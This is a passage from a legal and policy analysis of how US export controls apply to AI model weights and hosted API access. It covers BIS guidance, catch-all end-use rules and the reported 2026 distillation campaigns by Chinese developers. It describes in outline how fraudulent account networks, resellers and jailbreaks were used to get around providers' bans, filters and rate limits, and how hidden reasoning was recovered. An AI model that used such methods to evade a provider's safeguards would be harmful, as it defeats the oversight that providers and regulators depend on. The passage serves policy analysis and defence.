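Models learn largely from published text, which is outside the EAR, so many technical answers will be exempt. Just Security replies that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and that a reply to one person is not publication. It also argues that the company deploying the model is the exporter, because the company decides who gets access and with what safeguards. On this view, the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2009 letter, in which the provider was not the exporter of data that customers produced. BIS could distinguish the two cases because an AI provider's own model writes the answer.

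Even if the theory is right, it justifies controls on certain answers, not on all access. Most answers help nobody build a controlled item. The need for a licence also depends on the recipient. In Just Security's example, information that could go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence might need one to go to a South African in the United States. A general restriction would apply before the model had written anything, which Harvard Law Review compares to the "potential access" that BIS said was not a release. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend such a restriction as a precaution, by showing that the provider's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. That argument would be about how well one company's safeguards work, and it wouldn't make every query an export.

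The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, says that Congress defined technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use something, and that the EAR use "required" instead. Rozenshtein, however, quotes the EAR as using "necessary". With either word, the government would have to identify the item that the information is for.

### A copy abroad and an employee who can read the weights

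Suppose the laboratory puts a working copy of its model in a data centre in Seoul, and someone in Tokyo queries it. Copying the weights to Seoul is an export, but BIS's 2014 letter suggests that the queries are not further exports. The letter concerned a company that could send its encryption software abroad under a licence exception to set up a cloud store. BIS said that "no reexport of the software would take place" if foreign government users then used it there. By the same reasoning, the laboratory would not reexport its weights to Japan each time someone in Tokyo queried the model.

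The copy in Seoul is still subject to American law, including the rules on in-country transfers. When BIS added changes of end use to the definition of such transfers in 2016, four commenters objected that these changes were outside exporters' knowledge or control. BIS answered that it approves a licence for the use described in the application, not for every other use in that country. If the laboratory had a licence to test its model in Seoul and then opened the server to paying customers, it might need new permission, even though the customers' queries were not exports. A copy in Virginia doesn't carry this risk, because the rules cover only transfers within a foreign country.

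If a Brazilian server administrator in Seoul opened the decrypted file, that could be a deemed reexport of the weights to Brazil, unless one of the exceptions for foreign companies' staff applied. An administrator who only managed the API would be in much the same position as a customer.

A control on weights has the most force when it applies to a foreign employee in the United States. Rozenshtein observes that such a control would not affect ordinary API users, but would apply to Anthropic's own employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. For example, an Indian engineer in San Francisco might have an account that can open the weights file. Under BIS's 2016 explanation, having the account is not a release, but opening the file and seeing the weights probably is. Under 4E091, the weights themselves were the controlled technology, so it did not matter whether she understood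 them or learned much from looking at hundreds of billions of numbers.

Her employer might argue that weights, like object code, are unreadable to people and useful mainly to a machine, so showing them to her is no more a deemed export than giving her a compiled program. BIS left little room for that argument in 2025, because its waiver for the permanent staff of American and allied companies would have been pointless if showing them the weights could not be a deemed export. The question has mattered less since BIS removed the entry in November 2026.

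The 2011 letter would not help the laboratory either. In it, BIS excused a cloud provider whose foreign staff could see other companies' data, but the weights are the laboratory's own. A cloud company that only stored the weights for the laboratory could rely on the letter more easily.

If the engineer only chats with an internal version of the model, she receives no more of its weights than the user in Seoul does. But Just Security warns that internal models can be more capable than public ones and may lack their safeguards, so a foreign employee could obtain controlled information from them. It recommends the methods that universities and defence companies already use for sensitive research, such as screening staff, training them in the rules and logging what they ask.

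### What no court has decided

Sending the weights abroad in usable form is an export on any reading of the regulations. BIS's advice on cloud software was consistent for many years. Mayer Brown reported in a mid-2026 article on Mondaq that companies relied widely on the three letters and that BIS still had them on its website. Just Security writes that access to the two Anthropic models was free of export controls before the June order.

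Consistent advice from an agency is weaker than a court ruling, and BIS can revise its advice. WilmerHale calls the November 2026 rule on rented chips a "significant exception" to the 2009 letter. The Commerce Department departed from the letters in June 2026, when it treated access to Anthropic's models as a release. A customer sued but, according to Sawicki (2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order, so the case produced no ruling on whether a query can be a release.

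Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that when the department withdrew the order, the Commerce Secretary cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" and said that exports of the models no longer needed a licence, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". He did not concede that using a model had never been an export.

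## What weapons end-use rules already reach

In January 2025, BIS decided not to put new restrictions on API access, but its older weapons controls stayed in force. Under those controls, a provider may need a licence because of what its customer is doing, even if the model is not on the control list and its weights stay in the United States.

Export officials call these end-use rules "catch-all" controls, as Tongele, Johnson and other BIS staff do in their slides, *EAR Part 744*. Five sections of the EAR matter most for AI models.

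| Section | Forbidden use or user | Where | What needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, nuclear work outside international safeguards, and some sensitive work such as isotope separation | Everywhere except 22 countries, mostly in Europe | Items |
| 744.3 | Missiles and drones | Worldwide if they deliver weapons of mass destruction (French and British nuclear forces excepted). In 22 places, including China and Saudi Arabia, also other systems with a range of at least 300 km or of unknown capability | Items |
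| 744.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Worldwide | Items |
| 744.22 | Military intelligence | China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and some of their organisations abroad | Items |
| 744.6 | All of the above, in slightly different terms | Much the same places | "Support" by US persons, including services |

### Items and services

Section 744.4, BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, prohibits exporting an item without a licence if the exporter knows it will be used to design, produce, stockpile or maintain chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. The section covers an ordinary laptop as well as a listed chemical reactor. No licence exception applies. BIS considers each application individually and refuses it if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapons. The nuclear and missile sections have similar rules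 but apply in fewer places.

All three sections apply only when an item moves, which limits their effect on a hosted model. A laboratory that sent its weights to a weapons programme would need a licence, whether or not weights were on the control list. If the laboratory only answered the programme's queries, the sections would apply only to answers that contained unpublished technology, listed or not. A programme that used the model to translate manuals or tidy its accounts might never receive an item.

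Section 744.6 fills much of this gap. In it, BIS forbids US persons to "support" the listed weapons activities without a licence (*Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, eCFR, the government's online text as of August 2026). Support can involve moving foreign goods that the EAR don't otherwise cover, but it also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the weapons activity. BIS's examples include selling, servicing and financing, and Tongele and colleagues add consulting. None of the examples mentions AI, but a paid API subscription is both a contract and a service.

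This wording is broader than that of section 744.4, which applies only if an exporter knows that an item *will* be used for chemical or biological weapons. A service provider is covered if it knows that its service *may* help with them. Published information also seems to get less protection, because BIS excluded it from a part of section 744.6 on chip factories but not from the part on weapons. A provider that knowingly explained the open scientific literature to a weapons programme might therefore be supporting the programme, even though the literature is outside the EAR.

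"US person" is also a broad category. According to Tongele and colleagues, it covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. An American engineer at a French laboratory would have to obey section 744.6 even if her employer did not. The section does not apply where another department already regulates the activity, as the Treasury does under some sanctions and the State Department does for weapons.

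The rules on military intelligence are narrower than they sound. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, section 744.22, defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as China's Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. Nobody may knowingly send such an organisation any item without a licence, and BIS presumes it will deny applications.

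BIS extended the control on support to cover military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), it proposed adding ordinary military users, military production and other intelligence agencies, using a power that Congress had recently granted. Tongele and colleagues report about 70 comments on this and a companion proposal, many asking BIS to narrow the scope. As of August 2026, section 744.6 still doesn't include these additions. An American provider that knowingly sold API access to a Chinese army logistics unit would not break section 744.6 on that ground alone, though it might break other laws.

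### What counts as knowledge

Most of these prohibitions depend on what the exporter or provider knows. BIS defines knowledge to include being certain or nearly certain of a fact, having "reason to know" it, and having "an awareness of a high probability" that it exists or will come about. Investigators can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded facts they had or deliberately avoided learning more.

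New York University's blog Compliance & Enforcement explains that the high-probability standard targets wilful blindness and in practice raises the question, "What did you really think was happening?" The standard has been part of the EAR since 1996. It has also applied since 1988 under the US law against bribing foreign officials, where companies often claim they did not know what their local agents did with the money.

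BIS can notify a single company that it needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. For chemical and biological weapons, BIS may send one if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in a weapons programme. Under the rules on support by US persons, it's enough that an activity "could involve" such support. A senior BIS official can give the notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. BIS's general provisions on end uses require an exporter who receives a notice while goods are in transit to stop the shipment until it has a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and that it doesn't publish them.

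A company that already knows about the weapons work needs a licence, even if BIS hasn't sent it a letter.

### The May 2025 statement on training models

On the day it announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS also explained how the catch-all controls apply to AI training, in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It had concluded that using advanced chips to train models could enable weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS gave three examples of what might need a licence:

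- sending advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign data centre, who will use them to train models for companies headquartered in those countries;
- transferring chips that a data centre already has to such training, since a change of use can count as a transfer;
- providing any support or service, as a US person, that may help such training.

These examples apply only when there is knowledge that the model "will be used for" weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That condition is easy to miss because BIS put it in the sentence above the examples, and each example mentions only the training and the customer's headquarters. A law firm therefore concludes in an article on Mondaq that training a model for a Chinese company is not in itself a violation. It is a red flag, and the supplier has to make further checks before going ahead.

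Suppose an American firm supplied chips in mid-2025 to a Malaysian data centre, knowing that a Chinese retailer would use them to train a shopping assistant. The firm should have asked about the retailer and its plans, but if the answers were credible, the catch-all controls did not require a licence. If the firm had learned that the model was for the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, it would have needed a licence. Since November 2026, the firm may need a licence in either case if the retailer uses enough computing power.

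Law firms differed over how much the statement changed. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that BIS now expected more careful checks. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* went further, arguing that the guidance BIS issued that day, although not regulation, would "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters. This is too strong if it means that every supplier now knows its Chinese customers are training models for weapons. BIS described a potential danger, which doesn't establish a high probability that a particular customer is doing so. But the guidance would make it harder for a supplier that ignored a suspicious customer to claim afterwards that it hadn't understood why the facts mattered.

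BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if they had broken no rule. Data centres outside the United States therefore had reason to be careful about their customers even when no licence was required.

The statement deals with training, so its examples don't cover ordinary chatbot use, but they may cover distillation. If an American provider knew that a Chinese company was using answers from the provider's model to train one for military intelligence, the provider would be performing a service that "may assist" that training. On this reading, BIS could already object to some distillation without treating a query as an export, but only if the provider knew about both the copying and its purpose.

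### Three customers

Suppose an American provider serves a company in Seoul, and a former employee of the company sends it documents showing that the company analyses data for a chemical weapons programme in another country. If the provider checks the documents and finds them convincing, it knows that its service may assist the programme. It then has to stop serving the company, and it can't resume unless BIS grants a licence.

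The provider would need the licence even if the company used the model only to write invoices for the programme, because section 744.6 does not require the help to be technical. If the company also had an unrelated civilian business, the provider could argue that its service helped only that business, but it would need good grounds for believing so.

An anonymous accusation with no supporting documents probably isn't enough to make it highly probable that the company is doing weapons work. But if the provider deletes the message and asks no questions, investigators may later treat that as wilful avoidance. If BIS tells the provider that it needs a licence to serve the company, the provider has to comply whether or not it finds the accusation convincing.

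If a provider's logs show suspicious biology queries from an account it can't identify, not knowing the user's name is no defence, because section 744.6 depends on knowledge of the use. For biological weapons, the section applies worldwide, so the provider doesn't need to know the user's country either, though it usually would for missiles and military intelligence. If the user describes a plan to make a weapon and the provider's staff read and believe it, the provider has the knowledge the rule requires.

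Most logs are more ambiguous. A question about a dangerous pathogen may come from a student, a vaccine researcher or a novelist, and an automated filter will flag many of them. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are trying to make a biological weapon, and its filter catches 99 per cent of weapons-seekers and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag about ten weapons-seekers and 100,000 innocent people, so the chance that any one flagged user is a weapons-seeker is about one in 10,000, which is far from a high probability.

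The provider comes closer to knowledge when its staff read the conversation and see the user repeatedly trying to get around refusals, or when they ask about the user's work and receive a false answer. No fixed number of warning signs turns suspicion into knowledge. The sensible course is to suspend the account while staff investigate, because the model may already have given the help by the time they are sure.

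It's also unclear whether a company knows about a conversation that its software has flagged but no employee has read. BIS's definition refers to "facts known to a person", which fits an employee better than a filter. A company that told its staff never to open the flags, to avoid learning of weapons work, would be close to a clear case of wilful avoidance. A company with a long backlog of flags, or one that keeps no logs for ordinary privacy reasons, would be harder to accuse. Section 744.6 describes the checks BIS expects of people who deal with chip factories, but it doesn't order AI providers to search their users' conversations for weapons work.

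An anonymous user might ask separate questions that each look like coursework, perhaps from several accounts, and never mention a weapon. The provider knows that someone among its millions of users may be planning a weapon, but it has no knowledge of this user's end use. It therefore needs no licence, even if the answers turn out to be useful for building one.

Catch-all controls work better for an exporter with fifty customers than for a mass AI service. The exporter signs contracts, visits sites and can ask why a dairy wants a particular pump, while the AI service sells to people it has never met and uses software that answers them within seconds. Applied to such a service, the controls will mostly catch users who explain their plans, whom somebody reports or whom the government has already identified, and will probably miss a careful weapons-seeker.

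### How much help counts

A provider needs a licence to give even slight help to a weapons programme it knows about. BIS considers the size of the help when it decides on the application, and refuses a licence if the support would make a material contribution to the weapons. For a hosted model, officials would have to compare what the customer could do using the model with its safeguards on to what the customer could do without it.

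The Law Reform Institute's test doesn't provide that comparison because it recorded only what the models wrote, not how much further anyone could get by using their answers.

### Replacing knowledge of weapons with an easier test

BIS has already avoided the knowledge problem in another industry. In section 744.6, it notified all US persons that they need a licence for certain work involving advanced chip factories in China and other arms-embargoed countries, because that work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. An American technician who services foreign-made equipment at such a factory can need a licence just because they know what the factory makes and where its owner has its headquarters, even if they know nothing about weapons. BIS exempts many people who work for American or allied companies.

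BIS could try something similar for hosted models, for example by requiring a licence to serve companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. A provider can find out where a business customer is headquartered far more easily than it can discover a secret weapons programme. But BIS would have to argue that serving those companies could involve support for one of the listed weapons or military-intelligence activities, which is less plausible for a retailer's chatbot than for a factory that makes advanced chips. The rule would also miss anonymous users who give no company name, unless providers had to check who their users were.

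## Policy reasons for controlling the copy and leaving the service open

The law explains how BIS could leave API access alone in January 2025, but not whether that was wise. That depends on how much more dangerous a copy of a model is than an account with the company that runs it. BIS did not compare the two point by point in the Diffusion Rule. Its reasons for controlling weights, and its conditions for storing them, still rest on four claims about the difference:

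- Nobody can recall a copy, while a provider can cut off access.
- The holder of a copy can train its safeguards away, while a provider filters and logs requests.
- The holder can run a copy without limit, while a provider meters access.
- The holder can study a copy and improve it, while a customer sees only answers.

BIS also wanted people abroad to use American models for commercial reasons. Disputes between American companies and Chinese developers in 2025 and 2026 tested most of this reasoning.

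### What a copy gives its holder

BIS was most explicit that weights cannot be recalled, warning about terrorists who obtain them once. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's client note, adds a practical concern. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips, and BIS thought the same method would work even better with weights, because a file can be copied anywhere in the world instantly. Unlike a diverted chip, one diverted file can also run on as many machines as its holder can find.

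BIS also made the claim about safeguards in 2025. A model refuses dangerous requests largely because its developer trained it to, and someone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Providers also run separate programs that check requests and answers, and those don't come with the weights.

The claims about metering and study are less explicit. BIS required operators who stored weights abroad to limit how fast data could leave, so it was thinking about volume. Its rule for foreign-made weights, in AGORA's copy, covers any that someone has "further trained or modified", so it also expected holders to modify models. A customer with an account can modify a model only if the provider sells fine-tuning, and only on the provider's servers.

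"Without limit" was always an exaggeration, because a frontier model needs many advanced chips to serve many users. The United States has restricted sales of those chips to China since October 2022. A terrorist group with the weights but no data centre would get much less use out of them than a large Chinese company would.

A licence requirement doesn't stop thieves, since they won't apply for one. BIS addressed theft through the Diffusion Rule's storage conditions, but these protected only copies that companies had sent abroad under the rule. A laboratory that kept its weights in Virginia had no such duty under the rule, although those weights would have been just as valuable to a thief.

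### Selling access abroad

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the Diffusion Rule, it promised responsible foreign companies and countries access to the most advanced American models. In the announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule would help American AI spread around the world. BIS listed healthcare, education, food and climate change among the areas where AI models might help.

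Selling access also makes commercial sense for the laboratories because they are paid for every use, while a customer who bought a copy of the model could stop paying and start competing with them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent billions of dollars on infrastructure and charge fees for their best services. If they could sell only to Americans, they would have less money to train the next model.

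Access may also bring political influence. Gibson Dunn thought the Diffusion Rule would keep the spread of AI inside an American-run system, and that its security conditions would in time push many countries to align their technology with the United States. A hospital or bank that has built its software around an American API would find it expensive to leave, and its government would have a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. BIS referred to partners and allies in its announcement but did not mention dependence.

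American politicians recognise this kind of influence when China might gain it. In a report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that China deliberately distributes models with published weights to expand global dependence. The chairmen compared this to the telecoms company Huawei, whose cheap equipment small American carriers kept buying until Congress had to pay billions to remove it. The comparison fits a hosted service better than a downloaded model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever the developer does.

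Dependence also makes customers nervous, especially after the June 2026 order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. In the same month President Trump signed a memorandum on military AI that, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, requires vendors to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on. Foreign governments have the same worry but much less power over American companies. Some firms in their countries may prefer an open-weight model from China for that reason alone.

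The security and commercial cases conflict. A hosted model is safer than a copy because customers can be cut off, but each cutoff makes the service harder to sell.

### Cutting off one customer

Providers can switch a model off, but it is much harder to cut off one determined customer. Anthropic switched a model off in June. It restored access on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*.

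Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories gained access to the company's models even though it did not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The laboratories used resellers, who ran large networks of fraudulent accounts and spread the requests across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the resellers replaced it.

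In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI described the same market in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies reported that Chinese developers used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from, and that their systems switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

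Some Chinese companies could use US AI services without hiding who they were. The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the list mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchases. Export law did not restrict the subsidiaries' access to AI models, so in practice each provider decided for itself which Chinese companies could use its frontier models. Google allowed Chinese-owned companies to use its models in Singapore and Hong Kong as long as they didn't use them for distillation. OpenAI served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thought it could enforce its rules, though it later suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

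Even a successful ban stops only future answers. The customer keeps everything the model has already written, which may be all that a company training its own model wanted.

### How distillation works

Developers call the model that learns the "student" and the stronger one that supplies the answers the "teacher". In outline, distillation has four steps:

1. The student's developer picks a skill, such as fixing software, and collects a large number of tasks that need it.
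2. The developer sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them.
3. The developer throws out answers that are wrong or useless.
4. The developer trains the student to produce the answers that are left.

Models generate text one fragment at a time, choosing each with some probability. Suppose the teacher's answer continues with the word "because", and the student would have given that word a 10 per cent chance. Training adjusts the student's weights slightly to raise that chance. After many such adjustments, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, including on similar tasks it hasn't seen.

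The teacher model can also write the tasks, or it can mark the student model's attempts so that the student improves through reinforcement learning. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Anthropic's model Claude to mark attempts in this way.

Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor distils those models without permission. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over the line between theft and standard industry practice.

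Distillation is also hard to spot in a single request. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send that prompt, and it looks suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Foreign developers have also bought records of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A developer who buys these records may not need to send any requests, and the provider sees only legitimate customers and accounts.

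### The reported campaigns

OpenAI was the first to complain, telling a House committee in a memo on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models and had used intermediaries to mask their source. Seetharaman and Arámburo report in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* that DeepSeek did not immediately respond. Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic published figures for three Chinese developers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported more activity in September.

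| Accused | When reported | Accounts | Requests or exchanges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | Over 13 million | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI, over ten days | September 2026 | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Tom's Hardware |
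| People linked to Moonshot AI, and perhaps others, in July | September 2026 | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | Tom's Hardware |

The last two rows, Anthropic's ten-day figure and OpenAI's July figure, come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In the July campaign, users sought the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before answering, which the company hides from customers. OpenAI counted attempts, which it said were "not necessarily successful".

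Metering did little because the requests were spread across many accounts. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first report averaged about 700 exchanges each. In the ten-day campaign each account sent about 56 requests, fewer than six a day, and in OpenAI's case the average was four. Many honest customers use a chatbot more than that. A limit on each account restrains a person who has one account but does little against a company that can get thousands. Price is also a weak restraint. The three agencies say that Chinese developers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them.

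The training that follows can take little compute. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, the total would be 26 billion tokens. By BIS's formula, 6 × *N* × *D*, training a trillion-parameter student model on all of them once would take about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a six-hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the student has to attempt each task many times.

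The same calculation shows a gap in the rule's ten-per-cent test for training on another model's unpublished data. If the student model had first trained on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, Claude's answers would make up about a quarter of one per cent of its training data. The student's developer would have had to train it on those answers more than forty times to reach the limit.

### How strong the accusations are

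Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory "with high confidence" from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify much of it. OpenAI gave outsiders less evidence, and Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

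Both companies compete with the developers they accuse. Anthropic, which had long supported chip controls, also used its findings to defend them, arguing that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. This argument is reasonable for reinforcement learning and for building a strong student model in the first place, but much weaker for the copying itself, judging by the small number of operations.

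The three agencies' advisory carries more weight because it comes from outside the industry. The agencies go further than the companies did, naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They accuse them of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and say Moonshot trained the Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

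But the advisory has problems too. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its V3 and R1. R1 came out in January 2025, and neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available until the second half of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so no restriction on access could have kept it from Moonshot.

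The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese AI development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence shows that the developers found American models' answers useful, but not how good their own models would have been without those answers.

Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' charges and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* The ministry's claim may have some truth to it. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for one of its own models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributed the accusations to American unease about China's progress, especially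 with open models.

Despite these doubts, the reports are hard to dismiss altogether. Two rival American companies and three government agencies describe much the same methods, and the developers' denials in these accounts are general. The exact numbers and how much the copying helped are less certain.

### What the copies lack

Distillation transfers the abilities that appear in the teacher model's answers. According to Anthropic, the campaigns targeted its model's strongest skills, which were reasoning through long tasks, using software tools and writing code. The student does not receive the teacher's weights, so its developer can't inspect the original model or continue training it. The developer also learns nothing directly about skills that its questions didn't cover.

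Distillation also requires a capable student model. A small or badly trained one can imitate the style of an expert answer and still get the next problem wrong. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar concession in an April 2026 memo that accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. He said foreign developers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

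Kimi K3 seems to fit this description. The Decoder reports that it scored close to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but lagged in mathematics, and that a British test found its hacking skills far behind those of frontier models. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain both gaps. Other explanations are possible, such as Moonshot choosing to concentrate on what most customers want.

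A company that distils other models will not necessarily stay behind in the most dangerous areas. The agencies also accuse Z.AI of distillation, yet Anthropic warned in September 2026 that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Z.AI may have developed that skill by its own methods rather than through distillation.

The student model is also unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards. The provider's separate filters never appear in the training data, and if the developer saves only helpful answers, few refusals will either. Anthropic and OpenAI both warned in February 2026 that distilled models often lack the original's protections, though neither published a test of this with its warning. If they are right, distillation undermines BIS's argument about safeguards. BIS wanted to keep weights away from people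 who might remove the protections, but distillation can produce a capable model without them.

### Filters, logs and repairs

A provider's safeguards have limits even when nobody is copying the model. People sometimes jailbreak a model, which means getting around its refusals by disguising what they want. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the Kratsios memo lists jailbreaking among the techniques that foreign developers used. Filters can also miss undisguised questions, as the Law Reform Institute's test suggested.

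Logs have proved more useful than filters. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and it noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. If these companies had run a stolen copy of Claude in their own data centres, Anthropic would have had no requests to examine.

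Providers can also repair a hosted model. In July 2026, independent researchers showed that they could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They told the companies, and after the companies acknowledged the report, the same attacks no longer worked. Such a repair reaches every user of a hosted model at once, whether they want it or not, but a developer cannot force one on somebody who has the weights.

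By late 2026, there was some sign that these defences were slowing competitors. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation. That explanation comes from one anonymous source. The same month, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times its size. In its February memo, OpenAI had said that distillation continued and grew more sophisticated despite its efforts.

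Stronger defences can hurt honest customers. The agencies advised providers to look for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum use straight away. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists countermeasures they proposed, such as limiting how deeply a model reasons for suspected distillers or secretly moving them to a weaker model. But a business that has automated its paperwork may also send requests all night. If a provider wrongly suspected it, the business would pay for a good model, get a worse one and not know why. A foreign customer who reads that advice has another reason to prefer its own copy.

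### What Washington did about distillation

For most of 2026 the government responded to distillation with warnings, information sharing and threats of sanctions, but did not introduce a general licence requirement for access. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to identify foreign companies that extract American models, list them publicly and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In the Kratsios memo a day later, the government promised to share information with the laboratories and help them coordinate their defences.

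*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, urged the government to add specific accountability mechanisms and to address the connection between distillation and access to advanced chips. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and might impose sanctions within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pushed back, calling the Chinese models "excellent" and asking the government to let American companies use them. China threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back China's AI industry.

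Sanctions punish a company for what it did with a model's answers, so unlike a licence for access, they don't require the government to restrict the millions of foreign users who only want help with an email. But the government can impose them only after the copying has happened, and it has to prove who was behind the accounts.

### The four claims in December 2026

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
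| Nobody can recall a copy, while a provider can cut off access | Holding | Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026, which it could not have done with copies on other people's servers. Banned customers can return under other names, though, and they keep the answers they have collected. |
| The holder of a copy can train its safeguards away, while a provider filters and logs requests | Weakened | Logs exposed several campaigns, and providers repaired flaws for every user at once. But filters miss harmless-looking requests, users can hide who they are, and distilled models may lack the original's safeguards. |
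| The holder can run a copy without limit, while a provider meters access | Failed | Organised companies obtained millions of answers by spreading requests over thousands of accounts. The holder of a copy faces a limit too, because running a large model takes many advanced chips. |
| The holder can study a copy and improve it, while a customer sees only answers | Weakened | Only someone with the weights can inspect the original or train it freely, but a developer can use the answers to improve a model of its own. |

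## Extending controls to remote access: the bill in Congress and the November 2026 rule

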